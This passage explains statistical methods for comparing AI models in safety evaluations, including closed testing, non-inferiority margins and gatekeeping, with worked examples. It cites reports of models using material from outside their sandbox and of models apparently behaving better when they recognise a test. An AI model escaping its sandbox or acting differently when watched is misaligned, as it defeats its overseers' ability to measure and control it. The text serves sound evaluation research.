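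Classic closed testing rejected at least one more hypothesis than the textbook sequence of ANOVA followed by Tukey's method in 16% to 26% of the simulated experiments. Closed Tukey improved on Tukey's method alone about as often, in 15% to 25%. Both gains were largest when the three means were evenly spaced. Neither closed version ever rejects fewer hypotheses than the method it replaces. Closed Dunnett gained more, between 13% and 79%, but mainly because ordinary Dunnett never tests the pair that leaves out the reference.

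Choosing between the closed versions is riskier. For each version, Goeman and Solari calculated the probability of rejecting fewer primary hypotheses than an evaluator would with no correction. The table gives this probability when H12 is the only primary hypothesis.

| Version | True means 2, 0, 1 | True means 2, 0, 2 | True means 0, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic closed testing | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
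| Closed Tukey | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Closed Dunnett, reference 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gate on H12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gate on H13 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Gate on H23 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The gate on H12 loses nothing, as expected, but a gate on the wrong pair can often hide a real difference. With true means of 2, 0 and 2, groups 1 and 3 are equal, so a gate on H13 opens only 5% of the time. As a result, the large difference between groups 1 and 2 goes unreported in 85% of experiments, although an uncorrected test would have found it. When two or three pairs are primary, the loss from a badly placed gate reaches 91%.

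Classic closed testing and closed Tukey lose at most 11% in any of the patterns, so they are the safer choice for an evaluator with no firm expectations. The choice between the two matters little. In the earlier version of the paper, Goeman and Solari simulated evenly spaced means and found that the two methods gave exactly the same rejections 97.4% of the time, with power of 80.6% and 80.8%.

All the methods have less power when differences are smaller. With true compliance rates of 8% and 12% and 500 prompts per variant, a gate on H12 has the same 56% power as a single test, compared with 39% under Bonferroni's method. The chance that this pair passes the first threshold on its own is about 46% under closed Dunnett with variant 1 or 2 as the reference and 41% under closed Tukey. The power of both closed methods is somewhat higher than these figures, because a large gap in another pair can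 also allow the evaluator to test H12 at the 5% level.

### Comparison with Bonferroni, Holm and Tukey

Holm's method starts like Bonferroni's, by testing the smallest p-value at one third of the 5% level. If that is significant, it tests the next one at 2.5% and the last at 5%. Shaffer pointed out in 1986 that this is stricter than necessary for pairwise comparisons. After one correct rejection among three groups, at most one equality can still be true, so the second p-value doesn't need to be tested at 2.5%. With Shaffer's improvement, the evaluator tests the smallest p-value at one third of 5% and both of the others at the full 5%. This is another closed testing procedure, with Bonferroni's method as the test of H123. It needs no special software, and in large samples its first threshold of 2.39 standard errors is only slightly above closed Tukey's 2.34.

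*Pairwise comparisons of three groups* illustrates the difference with intelligence test scores from 41 people with anorexia (average 10.51), 40 with bulimia (10.00) and 40 healthy controls (11.85). The global p-value was 0.014. The Bonferroni and Holm columns below are calculated from the guide's rounded p-values.

| Pair | Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Tukey | Classic closed testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
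| Anorexia and bulimia | 0.422 | 1.000 | 0.422 | 0.701 | 0.422 |
| Anorexia and control | 0.038 | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.094 | **0.038** |
| Bulimia and control | 0.005 | **0.015** | **0.015** | **0.013** | **0.014** |

All the methods detect a difference between the bulimia group and the controls, but only closed testing also detects one between the anorexia group and the controls. Dunnett's method, which compares the patient groups only with the controls, gives an adjusted p-value of 0.069 for the anorexia group.

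Frane ran a million simulations for each of 45 settings. When all three means were equal, Tukey's method and classic closed testing both had a familywise error rate of about 5%. When only two were equal, the rate for Tukey's method fell to about 2%, while classic closed testing stayed between 4% and 5%. Classic closed testing has more power because Tukey's method keeps its strict threshold even when only one false positive is possible and a looser threshold would suffice. In Frane's simulations, classic closed testing clearly increased the average chance of detecting each real difference, but barely increased the chance of detecting at least one. An evaluator who needs only one significant pair, no matter which, therefore gains little by using it instead of Tukey's method.

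Classic closed testing can do worse than these methods on some data sets. In the plant example, Bonferroni's method gives H23 an adjusted p-value of 0.013, slightly below the 0.016 from classic closed testing. Classic closed testing never does worse than ANOVA followed by Tukey or Bonferroni, because those procedures also require the same first test to be significant. When comparing means from groups of equal size, closed Tukey never does worse than Tukey, Bonferroni or Holm used directly.

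Unlike closed testing, Tukey's method also supplies simultaneous confidence intervals, which are ranges for the three differences that have a 95% chance of all being correct. With classic closed testing, an evaluator can report ordinary intervals or Tukey's, but either may disagree with the significance tests. Frane therefore recommends Tukey when simultaneous intervals are necessary and classic closed testing otherwise. A safety evaluator usually needs to know how much more often one model complies than another, so the intervals may well matter more than closed testing's extra power.

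### Results that seem to contradict each other

If any two of the three groups differ, at least two pairs must differ, but a test procedure can reject just one pairwise hypothesis. In the plant example, only the two treatments differ significantly from each other, although the control can't be equal to both. Cribbie and Keselman (2003) call such results intransitive decisions in *Pairwise multiple comparisons*.

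Suppose the new model complies significantly more often than its safeguarded version, but the previous release doesn't differ significantly from either. These results don't contradict each other, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show it is true. The evaluator can claim that the safeguards reduce compliance and that the previous release differs from at least one of the other two, though the data don't show which. It would be wrong to write that the previous release performs the same as both.

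Closed testing makes this outcome less common than Tukey's method, because it tests the remaining pairs more leniently after the first rejection. Changing the pairwise test can also remove it. When Goeman and Solari reanalysed the plant data with t-tests that allow each group its own variance, the p-value for H13 fell from 0.088 to 0.048, and both classic closed testing and closed Tukey then rejected H13 and H23. With a rank-based test, the p-value for H13 was 0.063, which is not significant. The plan therefore has to specify both the pairwise test and the global test.

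A more frustrating outcome is to reject H123 and then find no significant pair, so the evaluator can conclude that the variants differ but can't name two that do. This often happens with ANOVA followed by Bonferroni. It can't happen with closed Tukey, closed Dunnett or the gate if the pairwise tests use the same standardised differences as the global test. Under that condition, these methods reject H123 only when some pair has already passed a threshold at least as strict as the one in step 2.

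Goeman and Solari describe rejecting H123 without finding a significant pair as extremely rare with classic closed testing. It can't happen at the 5% level when the groups are equally large and the tests use a common variance estimate. The sum of the three squared differences is never more than twice the largest one, so a sum big enough to reject H123 always includes a difference big enough to be significant in step 2. This outcome is possible when group sizes are unequal or the pairwise tests estimate the variance separately.

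An evaluator shouldn't expect a small sample to reveal the whole pattern of differences between groups. Cribbie and Keselman simulated how often several procedures rejected every false pairwise hypothesis and no true one. Two of the procedures are equivalent to classic closed testing with three groups. When group sizes or variances were equal, these two identified the complete pattern in 31% of simulations with an average of 10 observations per group, and in 39% with an average of 19.

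After a global test had ruled out equality, Cribbie and Keselman preferred to compare the possible patterns directly and choose the one that best fits the data. This method can't produce an intransitive answer, and it found the correct pattern in 37% and 48% of the same simulations. But it doesn't set a 5% limit on false claims about individual pairs, so it is better suited to exploring how variants differ than to supporting a headline about one of them.

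## Claims that a model is safer or no worse

A developer about to release a model usually wants to claim that it is safer than its predecessor, or at least no worse, and not just that it differs. These claims have different null hypotheses from H12, H13 and H23, and the two-step procedure for three groups doesn't control the rate of false "no worse" claims.

### Three claims and one confidence interval

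For a safety measure on which higher scores are worse, such as a compliance rate, let d be the new variant's true rate minus the reference's. The evaluator must reject d = 0 to claim that the variants differ, and d ≥ 0 to claim that the new variant is safer.

A claim that a new variant is "no worse" needs a margin, because even if two variants are exactly equal, no amount of data is likely to prove that the new one isn't slightly worse. Statisticians therefore decide in advance how much worse the new variant may be, Δ, and test the null hypothesis that it is worse by at least that much. Rejecting that hypothesis establishes non-inferiority.

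| Claim | Null hypothesis | Condition on the 95% confidence interval for d |
|---|---|---|
| The variants differ | d = 0 | The interval excludes zero |
| The new variant is safer | d ≥ 0 | The upper limit is below zero |
| The new variant is no worse | d ≥ Δ | The upper limit is below Δ |

The claims "safer" and "no worse" each concern only one direction, so the evaluator uses a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, which is equivalent to checking the upper limit of an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

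In the invented example, the safeguarded new model complied with 9% of harmful prompts and the previous release with 8%. Despite a p-value of 0.57, the evaluator can't say that the safeguarded model is no worse, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, which extends past the two-point margin. Against the unprotected new model, which complied with 12%, the interval runs from −6.8 to 0.8 points, so the evaluator can say that the safeguarded model is no worse, but not that it is safer.

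If the interval ran from 0.2 to 0.9 points and the margin were one point, the new model would be both significantly worse and non-inferior. Both findings would be correct, but a developer who published only the non-inferiority finding would mislead readers.

An evaluator who has shown that a variant is no worse can also claim that it is safer, without any correction, if the data support it. Knapp and Hartung derive this from closed testing in *Adaptive Group Sequential Three-Arm Trials Including Placebo for Showing Noninferiority*. A variant that is worse by at least the margin Δ is not safer, so the evaluator first rejects the hypothesis that it is that much worse, and any interval that lies entirely below zero also lies below Δ. They test every margin from zero up to a chosen maximum with the same interval. The evaluator can therefore always report the upper limit ("at most 0.8 points worse"),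 even if readers would have preferred a different margin. The evaluator can't pick the margin after seeing the upper limit and then announce that the model passed.

Developers make "no worse" claims when a change brings some other benefit. Drug companies do the same for a pill that is easier to take than the standard treatment and works about as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early tests of Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. The drop in blocked requests is the benefit, but it isn't evidence of robustness, because weaker safeguards would also block less. A non-inferiority test would need a separate measure, such as the share of attacks that get through, and a margin for how much worse the new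 model could score on it.

Anthropic also calls the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. Without a margin for how much worse still counts as comparable, the word could cover almost any difference the evaluation was too small to detect. The same problem applies to the election-integrity score that was lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error. If the margin of error is half the width of the interval for the difference, the true decline could be nearly twice the margin of error.

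### The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tests whether its models, when working as agents, use things they find outside their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on more than 1,800 items. Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

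The table shows 95% intervals for two sample sizes. The first set assumes that each model attempted 1,800 items once. The second assumes 200 items, to show how precise the same rates would be in a small evaluation. Both sets treat the models' results as independent samples.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 200 items per model | 1,800 items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 minus Mythos 5 | −35.9 | −43.1 to −28.7 | −38.3 to −33.5 |
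| Mythos 5.2 minus Opus 5.5 | −0.2 | −3.6 to 3.2 | −1.3 to 0.9 |

Both sample sizes, 200 and 1,800 items, are more than enough to show that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 on this measure, but neither shows that it is safer than Opus 5.5. With a margin of one point, 1,800 items are just enough to call it no worse than Opus 5.5. With 200 items, Mythos 5.2 could be using outside material about twice as often as Opus 5.5.

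Even the larger evaluation, which passed, had only about a 40% chance of establishing non-inferiority at a one-point margin with its 1,800 items per model, if both models had a true rate of 3.2%. By the usual sample-size formula, 80% power requires about 4,900 items per model. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples that to about 19,500.

A one-point margin is also less strict than it sounds, because it allows a rate of 3.3% to rise by up to 30% in relative terms. For rare but serious behaviour, a developer might prefer to limit the ratio of the two rates, or to base the margin on the number of incidents it expects in actual use. The choice of reference model matters as much. Sonnet 5.5 had a rate of 5.1% in the same evaluation, and Mythos 5.2 would count as significantly safer than that model, with an interval from −3.3 to −0.7 points.

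These intervals cover only random sampling error in one evaluation. The real uncertainty is larger when items are related. For example, Siren, a separate Anthropic test of the same kind of behaviour, has more than 1,700 items, but they are combinations built on 26 sandbox environments. The conclusion can also depend on which outcome the evaluator scores, because a model could be no worse on one and clearly worse on another. Faisal reports that in Siren the newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of items, but used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%.

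Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares results from behavioural audits in which Anthropic's reviewers examined the models' internals. This internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The audits were separate from the sandbox evaluation, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes behaviour. But if Mythos 5.2 restrains itself more often because it suspects a test, a tie in the test could hide a difference in real use, and adding more items wouldn't reveal it.

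### Why the three-group shortcut fails

The two-step procedure works because any two equalities among three variants imply the third. Inequalities don't have this property. If variant 3 is the least safe, then "variant 3 is not safer than variant 1" and "variant 3 is not safer than variant 2" are both true, even if no two variants are equally safe.

In that situation, a test of H123 offers no protection. If variant 3 is far worse than the others, the evaluator will almost always reject H123, and two true null hypotheses will remain. The proof no longer applies, but the error rate for claims of "safer" stays low because a variant that is far worse will hardly ever look significantly better.

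With a margin, this procedure can give false reassurance too often. Suppose variants 1 and 2 are equal and variant 3 is worse than both by exactly Δ, so both "no worse" claims about variant 3 are false. In a large evaluation, the test of H123 will almost certainly reject it, because variant 3 differs from the others. The evaluator then tests each "no worse" claim at 2.5%, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing. The two tests share the data on variant 3, so their errors sometimes coincide, and the chance of at least one false reassurance is about 4.5%, nearly double the intended level.

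There are three sound replacements, and all of them are still forms of closed testing.

**Ordered tests.** The evaluator lists the claims in order in advance, tests each at the full 2.5%, and stops at the first failure. To make any false claim, the evaluator must wrongly reject the first true null hypothesis on the list, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. This holds however the hypotheses are related, so the list can mix "safer" and "no worse" claims. The single-pair gate lets the evaluator test both remaining pairs at the full level once the first test succeeds, but one-sided claims are stricter because those two pairs also need an order.

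**Holm's method**, with an overall level of 2.5% instead of 5%, suits claims with no natural order. Shaffer's improvement, which skips the middle step, isn't valid here because two null hypotheses can still be true after one is correctly rejected.

In the full closure for three claims, the evaluator tests seven hypotheses: each null hypothesis alone, each pair jointly, and all three together. Each joint test can account for the data that the comparisons share, but the gain over Holm is small. When two claims concern the same variant, the better result must reach about 2.21 standard errors under a one-sided version of Dunnett's method, compared with 2.24 under Holm. Holm is easier to explain and good enough for most evaluations.

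In the Mythos example, the choice between ordered tests and Holm makes no difference. Suppose the plan claimed that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 and that it is no worse than Opus 5.5 within a one-point margin. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is so large that the first claim passes at any level, which leaves the full 2.5% for the second under either method. Both claims pass with 1,800 items per model, but only the first passes with 200.

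### The three-arm non-inferiority trial

Medical researchers have a standard design for this combination of claims. They compare a new drug with a placebo and an established drug to show that the new drug beats the placebo and is no worse than the established one. Schlömer (2014), in *Group Sequential and Adaptive Designs for Three-Arm ‘Gold Standard’ Non-Inferiority Trials*, notes that health authorities recommend this design whenever feasible.

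The placebo shows whether the trial could have detected an effective drug. Knapp and Hartung cite a regulatory argument that researchers need both comparison groups when they can't predict well how patients would respond to either. In the sandbox results, Mythos 5 serves as the placebo. Its 39% rate shows that the items can provoke the unwanted behaviour, so the rate of about 3% in the other two models reflects the models rather than a failure of the items to provoke it.

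Statisticians disagree about which comparison to test first. Pigeot and colleagues, who published a version of the design in 2003, require the established drug to beat the placebo before they consider the new drug, because they define the margin as a share of the established drug's advantage over the placebo, which makes no sense if there is no advantage. Knapp and Hartung object that an established drug can fail to beat a placebo in one trial by bad luck, and the researchers could then claim nothing about the new drug, however well it did. They first compare the new drug with the placebo, then test whether any shortfall against the established drug is smaller than a fixed margin, with both tests at the full significance level. Schlömer uses the same order.

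For safety evaluations, the later order is usually better. If the new model clearly beats the badly behaved variant, that result already shows that the items can separate safe behaviour from unsafe, so the reference model isn't needed to show it. The margin can also be a fixed number of points, which removes the main technical reason for starting with the reference. The argument of Pigeot and colleagues is stronger when the evaluation is new and nobody knows whether it detects anything. But a developer can check that with existing models before the new one is ready, more cheaply than a drug company could. If the new model fails to beat the bad variant, the reference's score is the best clue to whether the model or the evaluation is at fault.

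The badly behaved variant needs far fewer items than the others. Schlömer found that the most efficient allocation makes the placebo group very small, and one hypothetical example in the thesis plans a second stage with 204 patients on each drug and 68 on placebo. The difference in group sizes can be even larger with models. If Anthropic had run Mythos 5 on only 50 items and Mythos 5.2 on 1,800, the gap between their results would still have been more than five standard errors. The saved runs would be more useful in the close comparison with Opus 5.5. Both works also describe trials that stop recruiting placebo patients once the new drug has beaten the placebo, though researchers have to use stricter thresholds each time they check the results partway through.

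A series of non-inferiority claims can hide a slow decline. Schlömer illustrates this problem, known as biocreep, with three consecutive trials that each use a less effective comparison drug than the last. Models are released often enough for this to matter. If five models in a row are each allowed to be up to one point worse than their predecessor, the last could be almost five points worse than the original even though every model passed its test. A developer can prevent this by keeping the same reference model for several generations, or by comparing each release with an absolute limit as well as with its predecessor.

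### No worse than both others

Sometimes a release depends on a single claim about two reference models, for instance that the new model is no worse than either the current release or the main alternative. Because both comparisons must succeed, the developer can test each at the full 2.5% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The statistician Roger Berger gave the general argument in 1982, for what he called intersection-union tests. The combined claim is false if the new model is worse than at least one of the references by the margin or more. To make the claim wrongly, the evaluator would have to reject the true null hypothesis for that reference, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring the other test to succeed too cannot raise that rate. By contrast, when a headline can be based on whichever comparison came out significant, every extra test adds an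 opportunity for error.

Requiring both comparisons to succeed lowers power. If each comparison has an 80% chance of success, Knapp and Hartung show that the chance of both succeeding lies between 60% and 80%. With equal samples and a shared new model, it is about 69%. Adding Mythos 5 as a second reference would lower power by almost nothing, because nearly any recent model would pass that comparison, but adding a reference as close as Opus 5.5 lowers it considerably.

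The argument extends to any number of comparisons. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports (tests in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads). If Anthropic had fixed a margin for each evaluation and shown non-inferiority on all of them, the claim would need no correction for multiple comparisons. But the claim would have to cover every evaluation Anthropic planned, including any it left out of the report.

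The exemption also covers only the combined claim. An evaluator who fails to show "no worse than both" and then claims only "no worse than the current release" is again reporting whichever test succeeded. Anyone who wants that option should plan for it in advance, using Holm's method or a fixed order of tests.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Rothman's objection that adjustment makes real differences easier to miss is most serious in a test for harm, where missing a real difference is worse than raising a false alarm. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 66% power after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. The evaluator would then miss about one real deterioration in three, instead of one in five.

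The objection is sound for tests of whether a model has become worse, but not for claims of "no worse", because there the null hypothesis is that the model *is* worse. A false positive then means declaring a dangerous model acceptable, which is the mistake the critics fear most. Familywise control limits the risk of this mistake, whereas an evaluator who tests three such claims without correction has three chances to make it.

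Drug regulators distinguish between looking for possible harms and making a claim about safety. The ICH's 1998 guideline on trial statistics, known as E9, recommends mainly descriptive statistics and confidence intervals for side effects, and accepts p-values to flag differences that deserve attention. It supports adjusting for multiple tests when researchers run formal tests, but warns that missed effects are usually the greater concern. The European regulator's 2002 paper on multiplicity calls adjustment counterproductive when many tests serve only to flag possible risks. But if a company wants to base a claim on a safety outcome, the paper treats that outcome like a measure of the drug's benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on multiple endpoints also focuses on the outcomes that companies use to demonstrate a drug's effects.

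A developer should adjust for multiple comparisons when claiming that a model is safer or no worse, but report warning signs whether or not they remain significant after adjustment. This rule counteracts a conflict of interest, since the developer benefits from reassuring results and has little reason to exaggerate its model's faults.

The rule can produce false warnings. If three successive variants are equally safe, and the evaluator tests whether each newer one is worse than each older one at the 2.5% level, about 6.6% of evaluations will produce at least one false warning. With ten unrelated safety measures, the figure is close to half. Readers who see a warning in every other report will soon ignore them. A rival or a critic could also pick one unadjusted warning and present it as proof. So a warning should not be reported as established harm. The developer can publish the estimate,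 its interval and the number of comparisons, and say that a model is more dangerous only if the result survives correction.

Repeating the evaluation on fresh items filters out false warnings better than a stricter threshold does. A false warning has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same comparison, while a large real deterioration will usually show up again. Most model evaluations take hours or days to repeat, unlike clinical trials, which take years. The developer has to publish both runs, because otherwise it could repeat an evaluation until the warning disappeared.

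A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons reduces power, but testing each model on about a third more items restores it to 80%. The extra items can be a burden when experts grade every response by hand, but they add little work to an automated evaluation.

A strict standard for claims that a model is safer or no worse can do harm if it keeps a worse model in service. If the tests had narrowly failed to show that Mythos 5.2 was no worse than Opus 5.5, that would have been a poor reason to keep using Mythos 5, which took outside material more than ten times as often. A release decision has to consider which model people will use in the meantime as well as the evidence about the new one.

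## Ordering tests across several safety measures

A safety evaluation usually has more than one measure. Five measures and three pairs of variants make fifteen tests. If the variants were equal on all five measures and the measures were unrelated, fifteen uncorrected tests would produce at least one false positive in about 48% of evaluations. Running the two-step procedure for three groups at the 5% level on every measure lowers this only to about 23%, because each measure still carries a 5% risk of a false positive.

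Drug trials that track several outcomes have the same problem, and most of the available methods come from them. *Key multiplicity issues in clinical drug development* (Dmitrienko, D'Agostino and Huque, 2012) begins with the "win criterion", the pattern of results that would count as success. If a release requires success on every measure, each test can use the full 5%, as with the claim to be no worse than two references. If success on any one measure would support a claim, the evaluator needs a correction. Some criteria combine these two cases. For example, an epilepsy trial might succeed through fewer seizures alone, or through improvement in both drop attacks and seizure severity. The researchers would then have to split alpha (the total significance level, here 5%) between those two routes, but would need no further correction between drop attacks and severity.

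### Splitting alpha equally

The simplest plan treats all the measures alike:

1. Divide alpha by the number of measures. Five measures get 1% each, and three get 1.67% each.
2. On each measure, run the three-group procedure with that share in place of 5%, in both steps.

The chance of at least one false positive across the measures can't exceed the sum of the chances on each one, so it stays at or below 5%. This holds even if the evaluator scores the same generations on several measures.

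If alpha is divided among the measures, no result on one can block a claim about another, but every test loses power. With true compliance rates of 8% and 12% and 500 prompts per variant, a single-pair gate has 56% power at the 5% level and about 32% at 1%, the level for each of five measures under an equal split. An evaluator who wants to keep 80% power with five measures needs about 50% more prompts than with one. The shares don't have to be equal. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives an example in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that divides alpha among four outcomes in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The researchers must fix these weights in advance.

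### Serial gatekeeping

If some measures matter more than others, the evaluator can test them in order without dividing alpha:

1. Rank the measures and name the primary hypotheses on each.
2. Test the primary hypotheses on the first measure, using a procedure that keeps the familywise error rate for that measure at 5%.
3. If the tests reject all of them, go on to the next measure at the full 5%. Otherwise, stop.

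With one primary pair per measure, this means reading down a list of p-values until one exceeds 0.05.

The error rate stays at or below 5% for the same reason as with ordered claims of "no worse". The evaluator can get past the first measure whose primary hypothesis is true only through a false positive on that measure, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds however strongly the measures are related.

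Testing each measure only if the previous one shows a significant difference reduces the chance of reaching the later measures. If the primary comparison on each of five independent measures has 80% power, the evaluator has a 33% chance of confirming all five differences. The FDA warns that important hypotheses late in the order might never be tested, and suggests limiting the number of secondary outcomes.

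Combining a serial gate with the three-group procedure can raise the error rate to nearly 10%. Suppose H13 is the primary hypothesis on every measure, and the evaluator rejects it on harmful compliance. The single-pair gate then allows tests of H12 and H23 on that measure at 5%, and the serial gate allows a test of H13 on the next measure, also at 5%. If the evaluator does both, the error rate can exceed 5% because one of the remaining compliance hypotheses and the hypothesis on the next measure may both be true.

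*Gatekeeping Procedures in Clinical Trials*, by Dmitrienko and Tamhane, describes the same mistake in a three-group trial of a new insulin formulation, the standard one and a combination of the two. The researchers first test whether the new formulation is no worse than the standard. If it passes, they want to test whether it is better and whether the combination is no worse than the standard. With a wide margin, the first test is almost certain to succeed, so the other two tests are both run at the full significance level with no protection against errors in either.

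An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating the remaining pairs as exploratory or moving them to the end of the list. Once the evaluator has correctly rejected H13 on all three measures, at most one of the two remaining pairwise hypotheses on each measure can be true, so the evaluator can test all six at 1.67%.

### Parallel gatekeeping

A serial gate is strict when several pairs are primary, because failing to reject even one primary hypothesis stops all later tests. A parallel gate allows later tests if the evaluator rejects at least one primary hypothesis, but it passes on only part of alpha to them.

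Dmitrienko and Tamhane explain why researchers can't simply test the next measure at the full 5%. Suppose researchers test two primary outcomes at 2.5% each, and test a third at 5% if either succeeds. If the drug has a huge effect on the first outcome and none on the others, they will nearly always go on to test the third. The two outcomes the drug doesn't affect are then tested at 2.5% and 5%. If those tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 7.4%.

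The sound version using Bonferroni's method has these steps:

1. Test each of the *n* primary hypotheses on the first measure at alpha/*n*.
2. If the tests reject *r* of them, give the next measure alpha × *r*/*n*. If they reject none, stop.
3. Repeat with the reduced alpha. On the last measure, any procedure that controls the familywise error rate will do, including those for three groups.

With three primary pairs and one rejection, the next measure gets a significance level of 1.67%, but three variants allow a more generous rule. After one correct rejection, at most one of the other two pairwise hypotheses can be true, and its test uses only 1.67%. The evaluator can therefore pass 3.33% to the next measure after one or two rejections, and the full 5% after three.

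The more powerful three-group procedures don't work inside a parallel gate. After the first rejection, they test the remaining pairs at the full 5%, so they have no alpha to pass on until they reject every pair. *A Graphical Framework for Testing Hierarchically Structured Hypothesis Families* (Qiu, Yu and Guo, 2018) shows that such a test turns the plan into a serial gate.

A compromise called the truncated Holm test saves some alpha. It compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with

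[γ/(*n* − *i* + 1) + (1 − γ)/*n*] × alpha,

where the evaluator chooses γ between 0 (Bonferroni) and 1 (Holm). If some hypotheses remain, the next measure gets (1 − γ) × alpha × *r*/*n*.

Dmitrienko and Tamhane's example of a heart-failure trial shows the trade-off. One primary outcome has a p-value of 0.012, and the two secondary outcomes have 0.008 and 0.016. The other primary outcome has 0.034 in one version of the example and 0.087 in another. In both versions, Bonferroni's method rejects only the first primary hypothesis and passes on 2.5% to the secondary tests, which is enough for Holm's method to reject both secondary hypotheses. With γ at 0.5, the truncated test rejects all four hypotheses in the version with 0.034. In the version with 0.087, it passes on only 1.25%, which is too little to reject either secondary hypothesis.

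### The graphical method

Frank Bretz and colleagues published a more general method in 2009. The evaluator draws the whole plan as a graph, with a node for each hypothesis and arrows that show where its alpha goes after a rejection:

1. Give each node a starting share of alpha. The shares must add up to no more than 5%, and some can be zero.
2. Give each arrow a weight between 0 and 1. The weights of the arrows leaving a node must add up to no more than 1.
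3. Reject any hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its current alpha. Remove its node and send its alpha along the arrows.
4. Redirect the arrows that led to the removed node towards the nodes it pointed to.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no remaining p-value is low enough.

Write *g*(*j*,*l*) for the weight of the arrow from *j* to *l*. After rejecting *j*, the evaluator adds alpha(*j*) × *g*(*j*,*l*) to the alpha of each remaining node *l*. The new weight of the arrow from *l* to *k* is

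[*g*(*l*,*k*) + *g*(*l*,*j*) × *g*(*j*,*k*)] / [1 − *g*(*l*,*j*) × *g*(*j*,*l*)],

or zero if the denominator is zero. The FDA notes that the final conclusions don't depend on which eligible hypothesis the evaluator rejects first. The method controls the familywise error rate because the true hypotheses together never hold more than 5% before the first false rejection.

A fixed order is a graph with all the alpha on the first node and an arrow of weight 1 from each node to the next. Holm's method for two hypotheses puts 2.5% on each node, with an arrow in each direction. openpharma's *Graphical Multiple Comparison Procedures*, an R package, can run such plans. Qiu and colleagues make each node a whole group of hypotheses, such as all the comparisons on one outcome. This makes the graph easier to read, though they don't claim that it adds power.

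The choice of plan can change how many differences a trial confirms. In one published example, a diabetes trial compared three doses with a placebo on three outcomes, and eight of the nine p-values were below 0.05. Dmitrienko and Tamhane divide alpha equally among the doses and test each dose on the outcomes in order, stopping when it fails, which confirms four differences. Qiu and colleagues assign an alpha of 4% to the main outcome and 0.5% to each of the two secondary outcomes. One of their plans treats the secondary outcomes as equals and tests the doses in a fixed order. It confirms six differences, because a p-value of 0.026 just misses the 2.5% threshold and a later comparison with a p-value of 0.013 therefore can't be confirmed. Another plan ranks the outcomes and uses a different test within each, and it confirms all eight.

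### Three measures worked through

Another hypothetical evaluation uses the same three variants: the previous release (1), the new model (2) and the new model with safeguards (3). The measures, in order of importance, are harmful compliance, deception and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The results will inform a release decision, so H13 is primary on every measure.

The equal split gives each measure 1.67% and uses a single-pair gate on H13. The serial plan tests H13 on each measure in turn at 5% and leaves the other pairs until the end. The graph has this design:

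| Node | Starting alpha | Where its alpha goes after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| H13 on compliance | 4% | Half to the other compliance pairs, half to H13 on deception |
| H13 on deception | 0% | Half to the other deception pairs, half to H13 on over-refusal |
| H13 on over-refusal | 1% | All to the other over-refusal pairs |

The other two pairs on a measure share a node, and each can be tested at the node's full alpha because at most one of their null hypotheses can be true if H13 is false. Standard software would give each pair its own node and half the alpha, which produces the same result here.

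| Measure | Pair | p-value | Equal split | Serial gate | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | H13 | 0.030 | No | **Rejected** | **Rejected** |
| | H12 | 0.60 | No | No | No |
| | H23 | 0.007 | No | No | **Rejected** |
| Deception | H13 | 0.064 | No | No | No |
| | H12 | 0.041 | No | No | No |
| | H23 | 0.85 | No | No | No |
| Over-refusal | H13 | 0.0004 | **Rejected** | No | **Rejected** |
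| | H12 | 0.62 | No | No | No |
| | H23 | 0.0024 | **Rejected** | No | **Rejected** |

Under the equal split, the compliance result misses the 1.67% threshold, so the evaluator never tests H23 on that measure. The over-refusal result passes easily, and the evaluator uses the follow-up test to attribute the increase to the safeguards. Under the serial gate, the evaluator confirms that variant 3 differs from variant 1 on compliance, then stops at deception. In the graph, the evaluator rejects H13 on compliance at 4%, which passes 2% to the other compliance pairs and 2% to deception. That is enough to reject H23 on compliance, but the deception test still fails. Over-refusal keeps its own 1%, which is enough to reject H13 and then H23.

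The graph confirms the most comparisons here, but the serial gate would do better with other data. If the p-value for H13 on deception had been 0.03, the serial gate would have confirmed all three primary comparisons, while the graph would still have missed the one on deception. The graph also tests compliance at 4% instead of 5%, which lowers power from 56% to 52% in the earlier example, a modest loss for ensuring that over-refusal is tested.

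### When an early gate stays closed

In the example, the developer could announce the drop in harmful compliance as a confirmed result, while the rise in over-refusal, with a p-value of 0.0004, remained exploratory. In an example from the FDA, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001. The second result doesn't count as significant, although Bonferroni's method would have accepted it. Ignoring the first result afterwards would bring back the increased risk of false positives that the fixed order was meant to prevent.

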